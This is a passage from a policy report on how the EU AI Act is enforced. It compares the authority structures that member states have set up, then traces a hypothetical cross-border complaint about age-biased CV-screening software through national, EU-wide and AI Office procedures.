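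Hungary had no contact point on the Commission's list in April 2026. The list included Ireland's minister and omitted Denmark, which had designated an agency, so Hungary's absence is not evidence that the Commission objected to a minister in that role.

### Few notifying authorities, many market surveillance authorities

The EU states that had published plans by July 2025 mostly gave the notifying work to one authority and divided market surveillance among several. Pinto examined 14 such plans, two of which (the Bulgarian and the German) lacked official government backing. Nine states had one notifying authority each. Germany had two at that stage, Luxembourg three, and Finland, Ireland and Slovenia four each. The number of market surveillance authorities ranged from one to 13.

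The difference makes sense given how the Act divides the work. Few high-risk systems need an outside assessment, so there will be few notified bodies to approve, and approving them takes much the same skills in every sector. But market surveillance covers every system on sale, and Article 74 ties much of it to sector regulators. A later Dutch bill, from April 2026, would depart from this pattern by making ten sector authorities responsible for both tasks, according to the Future of Life Institute.

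Most states also planned to use existing bodies. Nine of the 14 plans used the data protection authority for market surveillance, while Czechia, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland left theirs out. Only Poland and Spain planned new AI bodies to serve as both market surveillance authority and contact point. Engler had expected Parliament's model to produce a dedicated agency, but most of the states that centralised instead added AI to the work of a communications or cybersecurity regulator.

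Pinto criticises the spread of authorities as a growing bureaucracy that conflicts with the EU's effort to simplify its digital laws. The main example is France, which has 17 market surveillance authorities that often share responsibilities. The criticism is fair where several authorities must handle the same AI system, but less fair where each has its own clear field.

The study's figures also leave out product regulators that a national law or draft does not name, even though they supervise AI under existing EU product rules. This helps explain why the figures range from one to 13, while CMS estimates more than 70 authorities per state.

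## Who would act against a faulty hiring system sold in several countries

In a hypothetical case, a German company develops CV-screening software and sells it to employers in Ireland and Cyprus. A Dublin employer using the software rejects a 55-year-old applicant, who suspects that it gives older candidates lower scores. The high-risk rules already apply, and the software uses a model that the company built only for this task.

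### The complaint and the investigation

The applicant can start by asking the employer, which as deployer must explain under Article 86 the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects the applicant. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can also complain to the relevant market surveillance authority under Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces from the amended Act. In Ireland the applicant must first find out which of the 15 authorities covers recruitment, though the single point of contact can presumably help. An applicant in Nicosia would write to the Commissioner of Communications.

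The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but the Act does not oblige it to investigate every complaint. The complaint also cannot win the applicant compensation, which requires a discrimination claim under Irish equality law. The European Commission's *Recital 170* confirms that the right to complain leaves such remedies in place.

The Irish authority can investigate even though the provider is in Germany, because the 2019 market surveillance regulation makes each authority responsible for products on its own market. It can demand the provider's technical documentation and, under Article 74, the data used to train and test the system. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. It can also request the system's logs from the employer. Employers must keep these for at least six months,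 so the best evidence may be gone if an applicant waits a year.

If the provider refuses to cooperate, Irish officials cannot search its offices in Germany, but they can ask the Federal Network Agency for help. The agency normally has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant, and it may refuse if the request would seriously disrupt its own work.

Ireland's equality body may want the same documents. The Digital Omnibus on AI rewrote Article 77, so equality bodies now request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or employer if necessary. The European Parliament and Council of the EU described this as a clarification. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to approach a company directly. The new route should help a small body dealing with a foreign company, but it also makes that body depend on how quickly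 another authority works.

The market surveillance authority checks whether the provider looked for bias in its training data, tested the system properly and made human oversight possible. It does not decide whether a particular applicant deserved an interview, though that is what matters most to the applicant. Article 82 also allows the authority to order measures if a system meets every requirement but still endangers fundamental rights.

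### From an Irish order to an EU-wide ban

If the Irish authority finds that the provider never checked its data for age bias, it gives the provider at most 15 working days to correct the system or take it off the market. Because employers in Cyprus use the same version, the authority must also tell the Commission and the other member states what it found and ordered (European Commission, *Article 79*). The provider must then correct the system throughout the EU. If it does, applicants in Cyprus also benefit, and the case against the provider can end, apart from any fine.

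If the provider does nothing, the Irish authority restricts or bans the software in Ireland and sends a second notice, which starts the period for objections.

| Time after the second notice | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | Any other state's market surveillance authority, or the Commission, may object |
| After 3 months without an objection | The Irish ban counts as justified, and the other states must take matching measures |
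| After an objection | The Commission consults the Irish authority and the provider |
| Within 6 months | The Commission decides whether the ban is justified |

The German agency might object, for example, because it had tested the same software and found no breach. If the Commission sides with Ireland, every state must restrict the software, and if not, Ireland must lift its ban. Even before the Commission decides, the market surveillance regulation requires other authorities to presume that the software breaks the rules, as Ireland found, unless their own investigations lead them to the opposite conclusion.

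This procedure is much better at controlling excessive enforcement than weak enforcement. Other states can object to a ban, but they cannot use Article 81 to challenge a decision to drop the complaint or accept a poor correction. If the Irish authority drops the complaint, the Cypriot commissioner can take on the work of a separate investigation. The Commission could take Ireland to court for failing to apply the Act, but one neglected complaint would probably not be enough.

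### Who can fine the provider

The Commission decides whether the ban stands, but Article 99 leaves fines to the member states, within common ceilings. A provider that breaches its main duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, and the Digital Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps. If the German provider has 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million, its maximum fine is now €3 million instead of €15 million.

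Article 99 does not reserve the fine for one country, so Ireland could fine the provider and Cyprus could consider a fine of its own. An authority must take account of fines that others have already imposed for the same infringement, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence, might rule out a second fine. The total the provider pays could therefore depend on which country acts first. If the Dublin employer let the software reject people without proper human oversight, the Irish authorities would deal with that breach.

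### The same case under Parliament's text

Under Parliament's 2023 text, the applicant could have complained to one Irish authority and gone to court if it ignored the complaint. Single authorities in Germany and Cyprus would have helped the Irish officials little, because the Federal Network Agency and the Cypriot commissioner already cover hiring software in those countries.

Under Article 59a, the authority of the state where the infringement "took place" would have led, but that state would have been hard to identify in this case. The provider neglected its training data in Germany, while the software disadvantaged applicants in Ireland and probably in Cyprus. Each of the three authorities could have claimed the lead or argued that another should take it. The rule would have worked well if the Dublin employer had caused the bias by choosing the wrong settings, because Ireland would have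 led and Germany would have helped with the provider's documents. The rule is least clear when the product itself is defective, and those cases most need cooperation across borders.

Article 59a required the authorities to seek a consensus but set no deadline and did not provide for cases where they could not agree. The European Parliament kept the procedure for objecting to a national ban, which would have let the Commission settle a dispute over an Irish ban but not choose a lead authority or make a reluctant authority investigate.

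Parliament's AI Office could have mediated but not imposed a solution, and the three authorities in dispute would have had votes on its board. Parliament's text would therefore have made it easier to start the case in Ireland, but could have made a cross-border dispute harder to resolve.

### If the provider built its own general-purpose model

If the software ran on a general-purpose model that the German provider or another company in its group had developed, the Commission's AI Office would be the only authority that could enforce the Act against the provider, under Article 75 as amended in 2026. If the provider had licensed the model from an unrelated company, the national authorities would keep the case. They could then ask the AI Office for information about the model that they could not obtain themselves.

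The Commission's AI Office would supervise a hiring system based on its provider's own AI model. The European Parliament and Council of the EU left some systems of this kind with national authorities, mainly in fields with specialised supervision, but hiring is not among the exceptions. These are AI related to regulated products, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, whoever developed the model. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026) names LinkedIn among these platforms, so the office would also supervise a CV-screening tool inside LinkedIn.

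The Commission would investigate the provider, but an Irish authority would still investigate the Dublin employer, because the Commission's AI Office covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. If nobody knew whether the software or the employer's settings had caused the bias, the Commission and the Irish authority would need each other's evidence.

The applicant could complain directly to the European Commission in any official EU language through its *AI Act complaints tool*, giving their identity, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the suspected breach. The Commission's AI Office may pass the complaint to a national authority if the applicant agrees. If the applicant went to the Irish authority first, that authority could send the AI Office a reasoned request through Ireland's single point of contact. The AI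 Office would then have four months to announce an investigation or explain why it would not investigate. Article 75 sets no deadline for finishing the investigation.

The Commission's AI Office can inspect a company's premises anywhere in the EU, order access to its systems and make the company's promises of improvement legally binding. It can impose fines up to the same limits as the national authorities, plus periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply. One decision can cover the provider's sales in every member state, which removes the risk that Ireland, Cyprus and Germany judge the same product differently. Before banning a system on a national market, the AI Office must notify the authority there, but Article 75 gives that authority no veto.

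Ireland could, however, learn less about the case. The provider would report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, which must forward the information to the authority in Germany, the provider's own country, even though the applicant was in Dublin. A Council of the EU working paper on the original proposal expected the AI Office to meet the same duties to cooperate as national authorities, including with equality bodies. If it does, the Irish authorities should still hear about the case, but not necessarily first.

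The case might also have to wait. The Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), and one German hiring tool may seem less urgent. The Digital Omnibus requires adequate resources for the Commission's AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

The Commission published draft rules of procedure for these investigations on 12 October 2026 and planned to adopt them by the end of the year. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that companies could access the evidence only through outside advisers. The Digital Omnibus gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of a continuing infringement. Under the draft, any of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would make it harder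 for a company to escape a fine by delaying, but would also reduce the pressure on the Commission to finish quickly.

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft but calls for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information. In the hiring case, these could include the applicant or one of the provider's engineers.

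### Disagreements within a country and between countries

Within Ireland alone, the recruitment authority, the equality body and the data protection authority could all examine the same software and disagree about how much bias testing is enough. A single AI authority would interpret the AI Act consistently for hiring and education, but separate bodies would still enforce equality and privacy law.

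A single authority in each member state could not by itself prevent disagreements between Ireland, Cyprus and Germany. The EU would still have 27 authorities with different budgets, priorities and readings of the evidence. It needs a rule about which authority leads and someone who can decide when they fail to agree.

Under EU data protection law, the lead authority is the one in the country where a company has its main EU establishment, so for the CV-screening company it would be a German authority. A Dublin applicant could still complain in Ireland. The German authority would prepare a draft decision, the other authorities concerned would have four weeks to object, and the European Data Protection Board would settle any remaining dispute by a binding vote. Parliament's text for the AI Act also had a lead authority, but its rule for choosing one was less clear and it didn't provide for a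 binding vote to settle disputes.

Even so, data protection cases have often been slow. In May 2018 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram. Ireland's data protection authority led the cases because Meta, their owner, has its EU headquarters in Dublin. It announced fines of €390 million in January 2023, after other authorities had objected to its drafts and the European Data Protection Board had overruled it on a central point. The Board's binding vote corrected the result more than four years after the complaints were filed. A lead authority can hold up a case for the whole EU. In the hiring case, applicants in Dublin and Nicosia would have depended on a German authority.

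The EU responded by adopting a regulation on procedure in November 2025. From April 2027, lead authorities will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and up to 12 months more in complex cases. The AI Act's six-month limit for the Commission is shorter, but it starts only after a national authority has finished investigating and has banned a product. The Act sets no time limit for the investigation, the stage at which long delays often occurred in data protection cases.

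The AI Board can help the authorities agree before a dispute begins, for instance by recommending common ways to test hiring software. It also has a standing group where market surveillance authorities exchange information. Ireland chaired the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), and the states compared their experience of market surveillance there. Uuk adds that the Board endorsed new rules under which it will elect a chair for two years. A longer-serving chair may give the work more continuity, but the Board's recommendations do not bind anyone. It cannot choose a lead authority for the hiring case, order the Irish authority to investigate or overrule a German objection.
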